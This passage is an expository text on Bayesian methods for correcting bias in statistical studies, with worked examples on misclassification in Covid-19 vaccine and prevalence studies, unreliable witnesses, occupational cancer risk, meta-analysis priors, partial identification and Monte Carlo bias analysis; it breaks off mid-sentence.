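*Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* (Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues, 2023) examines a study of people in Ontario who had symptoms and took a coronavirus test. Of the 3,874 vaccinated people, 57 (1.5 per cent) tested positive, as did 51,220 of the 302,761 unvaccinated people (16.9 per cent). In studies of this kind, effectiveness is one minus the ratio of the vaccinated group's odds of infection to the unvaccinated group's, which here gives 93 per cent.

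That calculation assumes a perfect test. If the test is imperfect, there are four unknowns (the two true infection rates, the sensitivity and the specificity) but only two observed rates, so the analyst needs outside information about the test. Eusebi and colleagues tried two sources. Estimates from studies early in the pandemic were about 0.68 for sensitivity and 0.99 for specificity, and using them raised the estimated effectiveness to about 96 or 97 per cent (the paper's text and table differ slightly). Estimates from Danish records were about 0.96 for sensitivity and close to 1 for specificity, and using them left effectiveness at 93 or 94 per cent.

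As in Santa Clara, specificity matters most where positives are rare. If the specificity is 0.99, we would expect about 38 of the 57 positives among vaccinated people to be false, but only about 2,300 of the 51,220 among unvaccinated people.

If the test's errors also depend on vaccination, there are six unknowns but still only two observed rates. In simulations with perfect specificity, Eusebi and colleagues set sensitivity at 0.975 for vaccinated people and 0.925 for unvaccinated people. The odds ratio came out about 9 per cent too high, which makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. Swapping the two sensitivities made the odds ratio about 4 per cent too low.

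### Errors in continuous measurements

A measurement such as weight or salt intake can be wrong by any amount. Suppose the reading is x* = x + c + u, where x is the true value, c is a constant offset, and u is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to x. The offset shifts the average reading by c. It does not change the slope of a line that predicts an outcome from the readings, because it moves every point sideways by the same distance.

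Random error leaves the average alone on the whole but weakens the slope:

observed slope = true slope × Var(x) / [Var(x) + Var(u)]

If the true values of the explanatory variable have a standard deviation of 10 and the measurement errors have one of 5, a true slope of 2 appears as 1.6. People with the highest readings tend to have positive errors, so their true values are closer to the average than their readings are. Random error in the outcome only scatters the points around the line, as long as it is unrelated to the explanatory variable.

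To correct the slope, the analyst averages over the true values that could have produced each reading, as astronomers do with faint sources:

p(x*, y | θ, φ) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(x* | x, φ) p(x) dx

Here y is the outcome and φ describes the errors. The formula assumes that the error in x* is independent of y given x. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, explain why this assumption often fails in health records. If a record gives the wrong date of diagnosis, the patient's supposed health at diagnosis comes from the wrong time, and the time from diagnosis to any later event is wrong too. The analyst then needs a joint model of the errors, preferably based on a checked subset of the records.

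### Witnesses of unknown reliability

We can treat a person who reports a fact in the same way as a test. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a source that is either fully reliable or completely uninformative. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable one answers at random, and says yes with probability a whatever the truth is. Let h be the prior probability that a claim is true and r the prior probability that the source is reliable. If the source says that the claim is true, Bayes' rule gives

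P(claim is true | report) = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a]

P(source is reliable | report) = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose a witness makes a surprising claim, with h = 0.1, and r and a both 0.5. The probability that the claim is true rises from 0.10 to 0.075/0.30, or 0.25. The probability that the witness is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.05/0.30, or 0.17, because a reliable witness had only a 10 per cent chance of making this claim, compared with 50 per cent for an unreliable one. Now suppose that other witnesses, whose reliability and reports are independent of the first witness's, make the same claim.

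| Witnesses who agree | Probability that the claim is true | Probability that each witness is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Each new witness makes the claim more credible, which makes the earlier witnesses more credible too. If the witnesses had just repeated what one of them told the others, their agreement would not count as separate evidence.

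An initially unlikely claim can end up more credible than a likely one. *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose two independent witnesses give the same answer to a question. Each is reliable with probability 0.5, and unreliable witnesses guess. If the question has two equally likely answers, agreement raises the probability of the chosen answer from 0.50 to 0.90. If it has ten equally likely answers, agreement raises it from 0.10 to 0.93, because two guessers would rarely pick the same one.

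Two positive results from one source can sometimes support a hypothesis more than one positive result from each of two independent sources. In an example from Bovens and Hartmann, an instrument tests a prediction that holds with probability 0.9 if a hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. The hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and the instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it gives a positive result 20 per cent of the time. Two positives from the same instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, while one positive from each of two such instruments raises it to 0.77. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works.

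The main objection to the model is that it gives a learner no dependable way to discover how reliable a source is. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, point out that it leaves out liars, since its worst source is only uninformative. They compared it with a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson that includes sources that systematically report the opposite of the truth. In simulations, learners received ten reports from a source they mildly trusted at first. Under either model, learners with no prior information about the claim generally failed to detect a systematic liar and judged the claim about as accurately as learners who never adjusted their trust.

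These learners judged a source by whether its reports agreed with their own beliefs, but the source had already influenced those beliefs. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares this strategy with checking a source's past reports against actual outcomes. The outcomes serve as validation data, like the gambler's painted coin, and a learner can use them to detect a source that lies as easily as one that guesses.

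### When selection and measurement both matter

Selection can depend on the true state or on the measured one, and the likelihood differs between the two cases. Suppose 10 per cent of a population is infected, the test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and positive cases are twice as likely as negative ones to enter the data (ω = 2).

If infected people are twice as likely to come for testing, selection acts on true disease. Infected people then make up 0.2/1.1, or 18.2 per cent, of those tested, and the observed rate of positives is

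0.182 × 0.90 + 0.818 × 0.05 = 0.205

If everyone takes the test but people with positive results are twice as likely to report them, selection acts on the result. The test is positive for 13.5 per cent of the population, and the observed rate is

(2 × 0.135) / (2 × 0.135 + 0.865) = 0.238

The second rate is higher because selection multiplies the false positives as well as the true ones. To recover the infection rate, we have to undo the steps starting with the most recent. Undoing them in the wrong order gives 7.5 per cent from the observed rate of 20.5 per cent, and 12.4 per cent from 23.8 per cent. The true rate is 10 per cent in both cases.

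In the Santa Clara survey, selection probably came before measurement error. Gelman noted that people with symptoms or a higher risk of infection may have been more likely to respond, a possibility his analysis ignored. If infected residents were twice as likely to take part as uninfected ones, an infection rate of 1.3 per cent among participants would imply a rate of about 0.6 per cent in the population they came from.

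Studies based on medical records often select participants on the recorded value rather than the true one. Shaw and Shepherd describe a review of the records of 996 mothers and their children, in which only 57 per cent of the children recorded as having asthma had it. A study that enrolled children because their records listed asthma would therefore include many who did not have it, and a model that assumed selection on true asthma would misrepresent how the children were selected.

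An analyst who does not know the order can treat it as another unknown. With an observed rate of 20.5 per cent, the infection rate is 10 per cent if selection acted on disease and 7.5 per cent if it acted on the result. The observed rate alone cannot show which is right, but it would help to know whether participants had seen their results before deciding to take part.

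## Setting priors for the biases

The analyst usually cannot estimate the bias parameters φ from the observed data and needs another source of information about them. The best source is a check on the study's own cases, followed in order by a random sample taken alongside the study, validation data from another setting, the record of similar studies and expert judgement. The further the source is from the study, the more the analyst has to assume about how similar the two are.

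### Data from the same study

Suppose a hospital re-examines a random sample of its patients and finds 100 with asthma, and its records had listed 90 of them as having it. With a flat prior, the posterior for the records' sensitivity has a mean of 0.89 and a 95 per cent interval from about 0.83 to 0.94. The analyst can use this as the prior when correcting the rest of the records. This prior doesn't rely on data from another place or time, but the checked patients must resemble the unchecked ones. They may not if the hospital re-examined only those who agreed to come back. Astronomers' injection campaigns provide similar information, because the simulated signals go through the same search programs as the real ones.

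Data from within a study can also inform priors for confounding. Morfeld and McCunney (2010), in *Bayesian bias adjustments of the lung cancer SMR in a cohort*, studied 1,528 German men who had made carbon black, the powdered carbon in tyres. Fifty had died of lung cancer, while national death rates predicted 22.9, a ratio of 2.18 (95 per cent interval 1.61 to 2.87). But more of these men smoked than in the population at large, and many had met other carcinogens in earlier jobs. If a share p of the workers and a share p₀ of the population have a risk factor that multiplies the death rate by R, it inflates the ratio by

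(pR + 1 − p) / (p₀R + 1 − p₀)

About 84 per cent of the workers had smoked, compared with 65 per cent of men in West Germany. A smaller study within the workforce estimated R for smoking at 9.27, so smoking inflates the ratio by a factor of 1.25.

Earlier exposure was harder to estimate. Morfeld and McCunney used silica dust exposure as a proxy for a group of related carcinogens, and had two assessments of it. A European database implied that 74 per cent of the workers had been exposed, against 2.3 per cent of men in general. A German expert, who did not know which workers had cancer, estimated that 16 per cent of the workers had been exposed, and Morfeld and McCunney reduced the figure for men in general proportionally, to 0.5 per cent. R was 2.1 with the database and 3.1 with the expert's assessment, which gives factors of 1.77 and 1.33. Dividing 2.18 by the factors for both smoking and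 earlier exposure gives 0.99 with the database and 1.32 with the expert's assessment. In the full calculation, Morfeld and McCunney gave each of these inputs a distribution.

| Source for earlier exposure | Change to the other priors | Adjusted ratio (median) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | None | 1.00 | 0.24 to 3.31 |
| Database | True ratio probably between 0.25 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.4 to 2.6 |
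| Expert | None | 1.32 | 0.70 to 2.04 |
| Expert | Exposure in the population about 2.3 per cent, uncertain by a factor of five | 1.40 | 0.8 to 2.1 |

(The paper prints the mean of the expert's prior as −1.16 on the log-odds scale. A share of 16 per cent corresponds to −1.66, which is also the value that reproduces the result of 1.32.)

Morfeld and McCunney preferred to estimate the risks from smoking and earlier exposure from the workforce's own data, because using outside figures would have meant assuming that these workers were like other people. The estimates were imprecise, and the interval for the smoking risk ran from 1.16 to 74. They still needed outside figures for the shares of the population exposed, and this comparison looks weak because the database counts people exposed in the early 1990s, whereas the workers' figure covers any earlier job. That difference may explain part of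 the gap between 2.3 and 74 per cent.

### A random sample alongside the biased one

In 2020 and 2021, England's routine coronavirus tests went largely to people with symptoms, contacts of known cases and frontline workers, so the share of positive tests was well above the share of the population infected. A separate survey, REACT, tested random samples of people registered with the National Health Service, but too few in each local authority for precise local figures. Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, used the survey to learn how far the routine tests over-sampled infected people. (This is Brieuc Lehmann, not the Lehmann of the two coins.)

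Their bias parameter is the odds that an infected person took a test divided by the odds that an uninfected person did. It is close to ω when only a small share of each group takes a test. Suppose the survey shows that 1 per cent of a region's million people are infected, and routine testing finds 2,000 positives and 18,000 negatives. Then 2,000 of the 10,000 infected people took a test, as did 18,000 of the 990,000 uninfected, so the odds ratio is 13.5. Suppose also that routine testing in a town of 100,000 in the same region found 300 positives and 1,200 negatives. Using the region's ratio, the best estimate is that about 2.1 per cent of the town is infected, although a fifth of its tests were positive.

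Nicholson and colleagues used a distribution for the logarithm of this ratio in each of nine regions. A typical value of 3 means that infected people had about 20 times the odds of being tested. They assumed that the ratio changed smoothly from week to week, so that data from nearby weeks could help estimate it in weeks without a survey. For each local authority, they then averaged the likelihood of its routine results over the region's distribution.

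To check the method, they compared its estimates with the survey's local results, which they had held back. The average error was −0.08, −0.07 and 0.01 percentage points in three rounds between November 2020 and February 2021. When they left out the January round altogether, the estimates for that month became less precise, but the average error was only 0.05 points.

The method assumes that the survey is close to random, which may not hold because some people declined to take part. It also assumes that each local authority has the same ratio as its region. This would be false for a town where employers send healthy staff for weekly tests, and the town's estimated infection rate would be too low.

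### Validation data from elsewhere

When nobody has checked the study's own cases, the analyst can borrow error rates from another study, provided the test, the patients and the stage of illness are similar in both. Such rates can differ widely between sources. The two that Eusebi and colleagues used for their vaccine study put the sensitivity of coronavirus tests at about 0.68 and 0.96. Groenwold, Shofty and colleagues (2018) give another example in *Adjustment for unmeasured confounding through informative priors for the confounder-outcome relation*, where they wanted a prior for how steeply blood pressure rises with body mass index. An earlier study of adults had found a slope of 0.77, but the slope in their own example, modelled on patients with vascular disease or its risk factors, was 0.32.

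An analyst who borrows a figure from an outside study should therefore make the prior wider than the study's own margin of error. If several such studies exist, the analyst can estimate the extra width from the spread between them, as Gelman and Carpenter did for the Santa Clara test. With only one study, the analyst has to judge the extra width.

### The record of similar studies

Some flaws are common enough that researchers can measure their usual effect. For example, if doctors can foresee which treatment the next patient in a trial will get, they may steer healthier patients towards the new drug. *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors* (Welton, Ades and colleagues, 2009) presents models for combining trials that have such a flaw with trials that do not, and takes its priors for the bias from earlier collections of trials containing both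 kinds.

One of the team, Sterne, in *Investigating and dealing with bias in randomised trials and meta-analyses*, gives figures from 250 trials in 33 meta-analyses, each of which pooled trials of one question. Where concealment was poor or unclear, the odds ratio for a bad outcome was on average 0.63 times what it was in sound trials, so treatments looked better than they were. The bias also varied. On the log scale, its variance was 0.25 between trials of the same question and 0.06 between questions, and uncertainty about the average added 0.009. If random error gives a flawed trial a variance of s², its variance after correction is

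s² + 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.009

If a flawed trial reports an odds ratio of 0.5, the corrected estimate is 0.8. Even if the trial is so large that s² is negligible, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.26 to 2.4. For a rare outcome, an unbiased trial with only six or seven events in each group would be as informative as this one. Additional flawed trials of the same treatment average out only the 0.25 component of the variance, so even an unlimited number of them would leave an interval from about 0.48 to 1.3.

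In a review of clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, 16 of the 21 trials had poor or unclear concealment. Those 16 trials carried 81 per cent of the weight in a standard analysis and 37 per cent after the correction.

These priors transfer only if the new trials are like a random draw from the same population as the old ones, and past results give reason to doubt that. Sterne also reports a larger collection of 102 meta-analyses, in which the average ratio was 0.83, a much smaller bias than 0.63. The ratio was 0.69 for outcomes that someone had to judge subjectively and 1.01 for death from any cause. A prior from the first collection would therefore over-correct a trial that counts deaths. Flaws also tend to occur together. Savovic, Turner and colleagues (2015), in *A new large-scale meta-epidemiological study on bias in randomized trials*, found an average ratio of 0.91 for trials whose method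 of randomizing was doubtful. Some of those trials presumably also had poor concealment, so applying both corrections in full might correct for part of the same bias twice.

### Expert judgement

Many biases are specific to one study, so there is no usable record of them. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) developed a procedure for such cases and applied it to anti-D, an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood that prevents them from making antibodies that could harm a later baby (sensitization). A British appraisal had found 11 studies, most of them poor, and had relied mainly on two, whereas Turner and colleagues used eight.

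They first wrote down the target question, and then an idealized version of each study in which the researchers' plan was carried out without flaws. Differences between the real study and the idealized one are internal biases. Differences between the idealized study and the target question, such as a different dose or population, are external biases. One assessor filled in a checklist for each study, and all four discussed it. Each assessor then worked alone to judge what effect a given bias would produce if the treatment did nothing. They marked a range on a relative risk scale that they judged twice as likely to contain that effect as not.

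To convert such a range into a prior, the analyst takes the logarithms of its two limits, then uses their midpoint as the mean and half the distance between them as the standard deviation. If an assessor marks 0.4 to 0.8 for the bias from comparing treated women with women from earlier years, the logarithms are −0.92 and −0.22, so the prior has a mean of −0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.35. For independent biases that shift the result by a fixed amount, the analyst adds up the means and the variances, then subtracts the total mean from the study's log odds ratio and adds the total variance to the study's own. The assessors treated biases that scale the effect, such as the bias from a stronger dose, separately.

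In a Swedish study, 2 of 529 treated women became sensitized, compared with 10 of 645 untreated women from an overlapping but mostly earlier period. Correcting for bias changed the study's odds ratio from 0.24 (0.05 to 1.10) to 0.37 (0.03 to 4.68). For all eight studies together, the odds ratio changed from 0.28 (0.17 to 0.46) to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). This combined estimate barely changed, but its variance almost tripled. A large study with two groups of similar size would lose as much precision if the number of sensitized women fell from about 90 to about 35. Using each assessor's priors alone gave combined odds ratios of 0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31.

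The four assessors wrote the paper together and had discussed every study before marking their ranges, which makes their agreement less impressive. A later reanalysis, *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, had one panel of four assess internal biases and another, chosen for its knowledge of anti-D, assess external ones.

Turner's method does not assume that a study resembles earlier ones, but it relies on the assessors' ability to understand how the study went wrong. We can test that ability where data on biases in earlier studies exist. Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, found only moderate agreement between the two kinds of assessment. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, propose ways of combining them, including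 a single Bayesian analysis that uses both data and opinion.

### From a range to a prior

Most people can give a range for a ratio, and from that range we can calculate the standard deviation on a log scale, which few people could state directly. Suppose someone who knows the clinic is 95 per cent sure that infected patients are between 1 and 4 times as likely to take the test as uninfected ones. A log-normal prior, in which log ω follows a normal distribution, suits this ratio, ω, because it treats doubling and halving as changes of equal size. The logarithms of 1 and 4 are 0 and 1.386. Their midpoint is 0.693, the logarithm of 2, so the median of ω is 2. A 95 per cent range spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation of log ω is 1.386/3.92, or about 0.35.

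The analyst should then show the person what the prior implies. Under this prior, ω is equally likely to be below 1.7, between 1.7 and 2.3, or above 2.3, and has a 13 per cent chance of exceeding 3. If that seems wrong, the person can revise the range. The prior also leaves a 2.5 per cent chance that ω is below 1, which would be a mistake if infected patients cannot be less willing than uninfected ones to take the test.

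The table shows how the prior affects the estimate from the clinic's 30 positives in 100, again assuming a test without errors.

| Belief about ω | Median of ω | 95 per cent range of ω | Estimated infection rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 (no bias) | 1 | none | 0.30 | 0.22 to 0.40 |
| Bias in an unknown direction | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| 95 per cent sure of 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 to 4 | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
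| 67 per cent sure of 1 to 4 | 2 | 0.5 to 7.8 | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.47 |

The last two rows come from the same pair of numbers, so it matters how sure the person is. When asked for a range they are nearly certain about, people tend to make it too narrow. Turner and colleagues asked for 67 per cent ranges because people judge moderate levels of confidence better.

A prior centred on no bias widens the interval but leaves the estimate where it was. This is appropriate only if the analyst has no idea which direction the bias runs in. An analyst who believes that sick people seek out tests, but centres the prior on 1 to seem neutral, reports an infection rate of 30 per cent while believing the true rate is lower. Turner and colleagues advised assessors to rate the bias in favour of the treatment and the bias against it separately before marking any numbers, to bring out the direction.

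An analyst could instead fix φ at several values and report the result for each. Wijesuriya and colleagues point out that with several biases there are soon too many combinations to summarize, which is a practical reason to use distributions.

### Biases that go together

If two biases have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ on the log scale and correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

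If the two biases are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.35, the result is uncertain by a factor of 2.6 in either direction. If their correlation is 0.8, the factor rises to 3.7. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they treated dose and timing as separate biases when one combined judgement would have been better. They also ignored correlation between studies, although studies of the same treatment are likely to err in the same direction. For both reasons, their final interval is probably too narrow.

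Correlation has the opposite effect when an analyst compares two groups, because biases they share partly cancel. If ω has a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log scale in each group, the comparison is uncertain by a factor of 2.6 when the two values are independent, but only 1.5 when their correlation is 0.8. Independent priors would allow sick smokers to come to the clinic in large numbers while sick non-smokers avoided it, which few people would think likely.

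In the carbon black study, allowing for correlation hardly changed the interval. Morfeld and McCunney set a correlation of 0.8 between the shares of smokers in the workforce and in the population, and did the same for silica. The interval moved from 0.4–2.5 to 0.4–2.6 with the database and stayed at 0.7–1.9 with the expert. Most of the uncertainty was probably about how dangerous the earlier exposures were, which these correlations did not affect. Smoking and earlier exposure were also correlated among the workers, but Morfeld and McCunney still treated the two biases as independent because they had already adjusted the effect of exposure for smoking.

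When biases have a common cause, such as a faulty test used in both groups, modelling the cause is often easier than guessing the correlation between the biases.

### Counting the same evidence once

In the model of witnesses, a surprising claim made the witness less credible through Bayes' rule alone. Someone who had already rated the witness less credible because the claim was surprising would count the surprise twice. The same thing happens if an assessor decides that a study must be badly biased because its effect is startlingly large. Turner and colleagues therefore say that assessors should not base their ranges on the size of the observed effect, and suggest that a third party could conceal the results from them, although their own assessors read the original papers.

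Using the same people twice is not necessarily a mistake. The carbon black study took its count of deaths and its estimates of R from the same workforce, but the number of men who died and their smoking histories are different information.

England's local infection estimates use a town's routine test results twice, first with the rest of the region's results to estimate the region's bias, and then alone when the analyst corrects them for that bias. This does little harm when the town is a small part of the region. If the analyst fits everything in one model, faulty local data could also distort the estimate of the bias. *Interoperability of statistical models in pandemic preparedness* (Nicholson, Blangiardo and colleagues, 2021), a companion paper, discusses "cut" posteriors, which let information flow from the random survey to the local estimates but not back. Cut posteriors deliberately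 depart from Bayes' rule, because the rule is reliable only if every part of the model is roughly right.

### Can analysts choose their answer?

Critics object that an analyst can get almost any result by choosing a suitable prior for the bias. *Unsafe Injection Is Associated with Higher HIV Testing after Bayesian Adjustment* (2020) gives this objection some support. In it, Navadeh, Mirzazadeh and colleagues examined whether drug users in San Francisco who shared or reused equipment were more likely to go without an HIV test. Before correction, the risk ratio was 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03). The study had not measured knowledge about HIV, so two experts supplied priors for how common poor knowledge was and how much it mattered. One expert's prior put poor knowledge among unsafe injectors at around 5 per cent, and the other's at 20 to 40 per cent. The corrected ratio was 0.95 (0.84 to 1.08) with the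 lower figures and 0.82 (0.64 to 0.99) with the higher ones. The researchers acknowledge that the priors did not overlap, so at least one was wrong, and they recommend consulting more experts. But their abstract reports only the 0.82 result, and the claim in their title depends on it.

The usual reply is Greenland's point that leaving φ out is also a choice of prior, one that puts all its weight on no bias. Turner and colleagues argue similarly that discarding weak studies and treating the rest as perfect is a stronger judgement than any their assessors made. In the clinic's table, the interval of 0.22 to 0.40 is correct only for someone certain that sick people are no keener than others to take a test, even though it looks the most objective of the four.

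Every analysis requires judgement, but some judgements are better than others. A confident prior centred on the wrong value can lead to worse conclusions than making no correction. Ignoring bias also has one advantage as a convention, because everyone applies it in the same way and an analyst cannot adjust it after seeing the result.

An analyst has as much freedom in choosing which biases to include as in setting the priors. The carbon black industry's association funded the German study, and both authors advised it, though they state that it did not influence the paper. They corrected for two biases that raised the death rate ratio. They had too few deaths to correct for the tendency of healthier men to stay in a job longer, which usually makes the work look safer than it is. Their intervals for the ratio still reach 2 or more, so the analysis weakens the evidence that carbon black causes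 cancer without showing that it is harmless.

Analysts can limit this freedom by fixing the priors before they see the results and publishing them. For politically sensitive decisions, Turner and colleagues suggest that the interested parties approve the assessors in advance and then rerun the analysis with the priors they dispute. Combining a typical set of observational studies takes priors for tens of parameters, and the result can be very sensitive to them. In *Understanding and quantifying uncertainty due to multiple biases in meta-analyses*, Mak therefore asks experts only for the lowest and highest plausible value of each bias, and not which values in between are more likely. He then reports the most extreme posteriors that any values within those bounds could produce. When he applied this method to studies of electromagnetic fields and childhood leukaemia, the intervals were generally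 wider than those from the standard approach.

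## Computing the posterior and seeing what the data cannot settle

Once an analyst has chosen a likelihood and priors, Bayes' rule determines the posterior. Calculating it usually takes a computer, but we can work out one simple case by hand. That case shows why some uncertainty about θ remains however much data the analyst collects.

### How much more data can help

Take again the clinic where 30 per cent of tests are positive, and an analyst who has no idea which direction the selection bias runs in. The analyst gives log ω a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.35, and logit θ a flat one. If the test makes no errors, then as before

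logit θ = logit q − log ω

With n tests, the uncertainty about logit q is roughly normal, with a variance of 1/(n × 0.3 × 0.7). Changing ω only slides logit θ up or down, and a flat prior gives every position the same weight. Every value of ω therefore predicts the results equally well, and the analyst's beliefs about ω stay as they were. The two sources of uncertainty are independent, so their variances add:

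variance of logit θ = 1/(0.21n) + 0.35²

| Number of tests | Standard deviation from chance | Standard deviation of logit θ | 95 per cent interval for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.46 |

Running a hundred times as many tests reduces the total standard deviation by only 15 per cent. Information about ω would help more. Halving the standard deviation of log ω would reduce the total standard deviation to 0.28 with the original 100 tests, which is lower than any number of tests could make it with the wider prior.

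### What the prior decides

In this example q is identified, because unlimited tests would reveal it, but θ and ω are not. The statistician Paul Gustafson has developed a general account of such models, which *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) uses. The main step is to rewrite the unknowns so that the data depend on only some of them. If the data depend on θ and φ only through the effective parameter θ′, we can work with θ′ and φ instead of θ and φ. The posterior is then

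p(θ′, φ | x) ∝ p(x | θ′) p(θ′) × p(φ | θ′)

The data x appear only in the first factor, so they change the analyst's beliefs about θ′ but not the probabilities of φ for any given θ′. Greenland derives this result for a study with a mismeasured exposure, where the full model has eight parameters and the data consist of four counts.

As the data accumulate, the posterior for θ′ concentrates at its true value, and the posterior for φ approaches the prior for φ conditional on that value. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves a general version, in which the data determine the region of possible values and the prior determines the probabilities inside it. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) describes splitting the prior from the start into a prior for the identified part and a conditional prior for the rest. Readers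 can then see which part of the prior no amount of data will change.

The analyst's beliefs about φ can still change if the prior connects φ to θ′. Suppose the analyst expected an infection rate of about 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.35 on the log-odds scale, and a huge sample then comes back 30 per cent positive, a gap of 1.35 in log odds. Either the infection is more common than expected or infected patients are keener to take the test, and no number of further tests could show which. Because the priors on the log odds of θ and on log ω have the same standard deviation, the posterior splits the gap evenly and puts θ at about 18 per cent and ω at about 2. If the standard deviation for log ω had been twice as large, four fifths of the gap would have gone to ω, and the estimate of θ would have been 13 per cent.

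The same applies to an analyst who thinks there may be no bias. Suppose that, before seeing the sample, the analyst gave probability one half to ω being exactly 1 and one half to the original normal prior for log ω. The result of 30 per cent is about 29 times as probable under the model that allows bias as under the model without it, so the probability of no bias falls to about 3 per cent. More data would leave it there, whereas in an identified model they would push it towards 0 or 1.

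### When the data limit the bias

Data can rule out some values of φ. If a test is better than useless, the share of positives cannot be lower than the rate of false positives, so specificity is at least 1 − q. Suppose the analyst thinks a test's specificity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.90 to 1, and then 2 per cent of a huge sample test positive. This rules out any specificity below 0.98. If the test detects every infection and the prior on θ is flat, the infection rate is about equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The range for specificity has shrunk from ten percentage points to two, and testing more people will not narrow it further. For the same reason, the low rate of positives in the Santa Clara survey was evidence that the test's specificity was high.

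Corbin, Haslett and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparison of Sensitivity-Specificity Imputation, Direct Imputation and Fully Bayesian Analysis*, used this reasoning on a New Zealand study of smoking and lung cancer. They added errors to the smoking records, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, so that they could compare methods for recovering the original result. After the errors, the records listed 76 per cent of the men with lung cancer as smokers, so the sensitivity had to be above 0.76. The records also listed 41 per cent of the women without lung cancer as smokers, so the specificity had to be above 0.59. The limit on sensitivity was close to the true value of 0.80, but the limit on specificity was too far below 0.90 to be of much use.

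Observed data can exclude many values of the bias parameters, as Corbin and colleagues' example shows, but they cannot identify a single value. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software, therefore goes too far when it states that observed data alone cannot inform these values.

### Telling a biased learner from an unbiased one

A similar problem arises when an observer tries to work out whether someone else learns from distorted evidence. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied this problem because AI systems often infer what people want from what they do. In their model, a learner repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability μ. The learner has a probability distribution for each machine's payout rate, draws one value from each before every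 play, and chooses the machine with the highest draw. This rule is called Thompson sampling.

A biased learner records a win as a win with probability u and a loss as a win with probability v, and then updates by Bayes' rule as if the record were accurate. The rate of recorded wins is

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

which is the formula for a test with sensitivity u and specificity 1 − v. In one simulation, u was 0.75 and v was 0.15, and four machines paid out 20, 50, 60 and 35 per cent of the time. The biased learner therefore recorded wins 27, 45, 51 and 36 per cent of the time.

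An unbiased learner with the same prior, whose machines really do pay out at those recorded rates, would produce any given sequence of choices with the same probability as the biased learner. The two are equally likely to make any given first choice and equally likely to record a win. After the same record they have the same beliefs, so the same is true of every later play. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't tell the two learners apart, and if the observer starts with a probability of one half that the learner is biased, it stays at one half.

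Biechy and colleagues gave statistical classifiers 500 choices from each simulated learner. The classifiers were right about half the time, even when u was 0.3 and v was 0.8, a distortion that leads the learner to prefer the worst machine.

The proof assumes that the distortion is fixed, whatever the learner's beliefs or earlier results, and that the two learners share a prior and a rule for choosing. The result matches a biased learner in one environment with an unbiased learner in another, so the observer must consider both environments possible. With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, the recorded rates always lie between 15 and 75 per cent. If an observer inferred from the choices that a learner was recording wins 95 per cent of the time, that would be evidence against this particular distortion, just as a low rate of positives is evidence against poor specificity.

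An observer who also sees the actual payouts can tell the learners apart, because the two environments pay out at different rates. Intervening can also work, depending on the kind of bias. Someone with confirmation bias tends to record a loss as a win on a machine they already believe in. If the observer makes that machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased learner gives up on it while the biased learner keeps playing. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite number of forced losses is enough if the learner is already confident in the machine. In a simulation, 16 were enough for an observer who started with even odds to identify the learner correctly about 95 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues point out that even 16 staged failures would be far too disruptive for real users.

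If a fixed distortion has v = 0, an observer can learn nothing about it from forced losses, because both learners record every forced loss as a loss. If v is above zero, the learners behave differently, but Biechy and colleagues did not work out how quickly an observer could tell them apart. They also leave open whether an observer could ever detect confirmation bias from choices alone.

### Draw, correct and repeat

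The simplest way to compute with a prior on φ is Monte Carlo bias analysis, which epidemiologists also call probabilistic bias analysis. It has four steps:

1. Draw a value of φ from its prior.
2. Correct the data as if that value were true.
3. Add a random amount to represent sampling error.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and report the median and the middle 95 per cent of the results.

For the clinic with 100 tests, the analyst might draw a log ω of 0.3. Subtracting it from logit q, which is −0.85, gives −1.15. Adding the random amount, say 0.1, gives −1.05, which is an infection rate of 26 per cent. Repeating this many times gives the same standard deviation of 0.41 that we found by hand.

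To see when this shortcut works, we can write the full Bayesian posterior in two parts:

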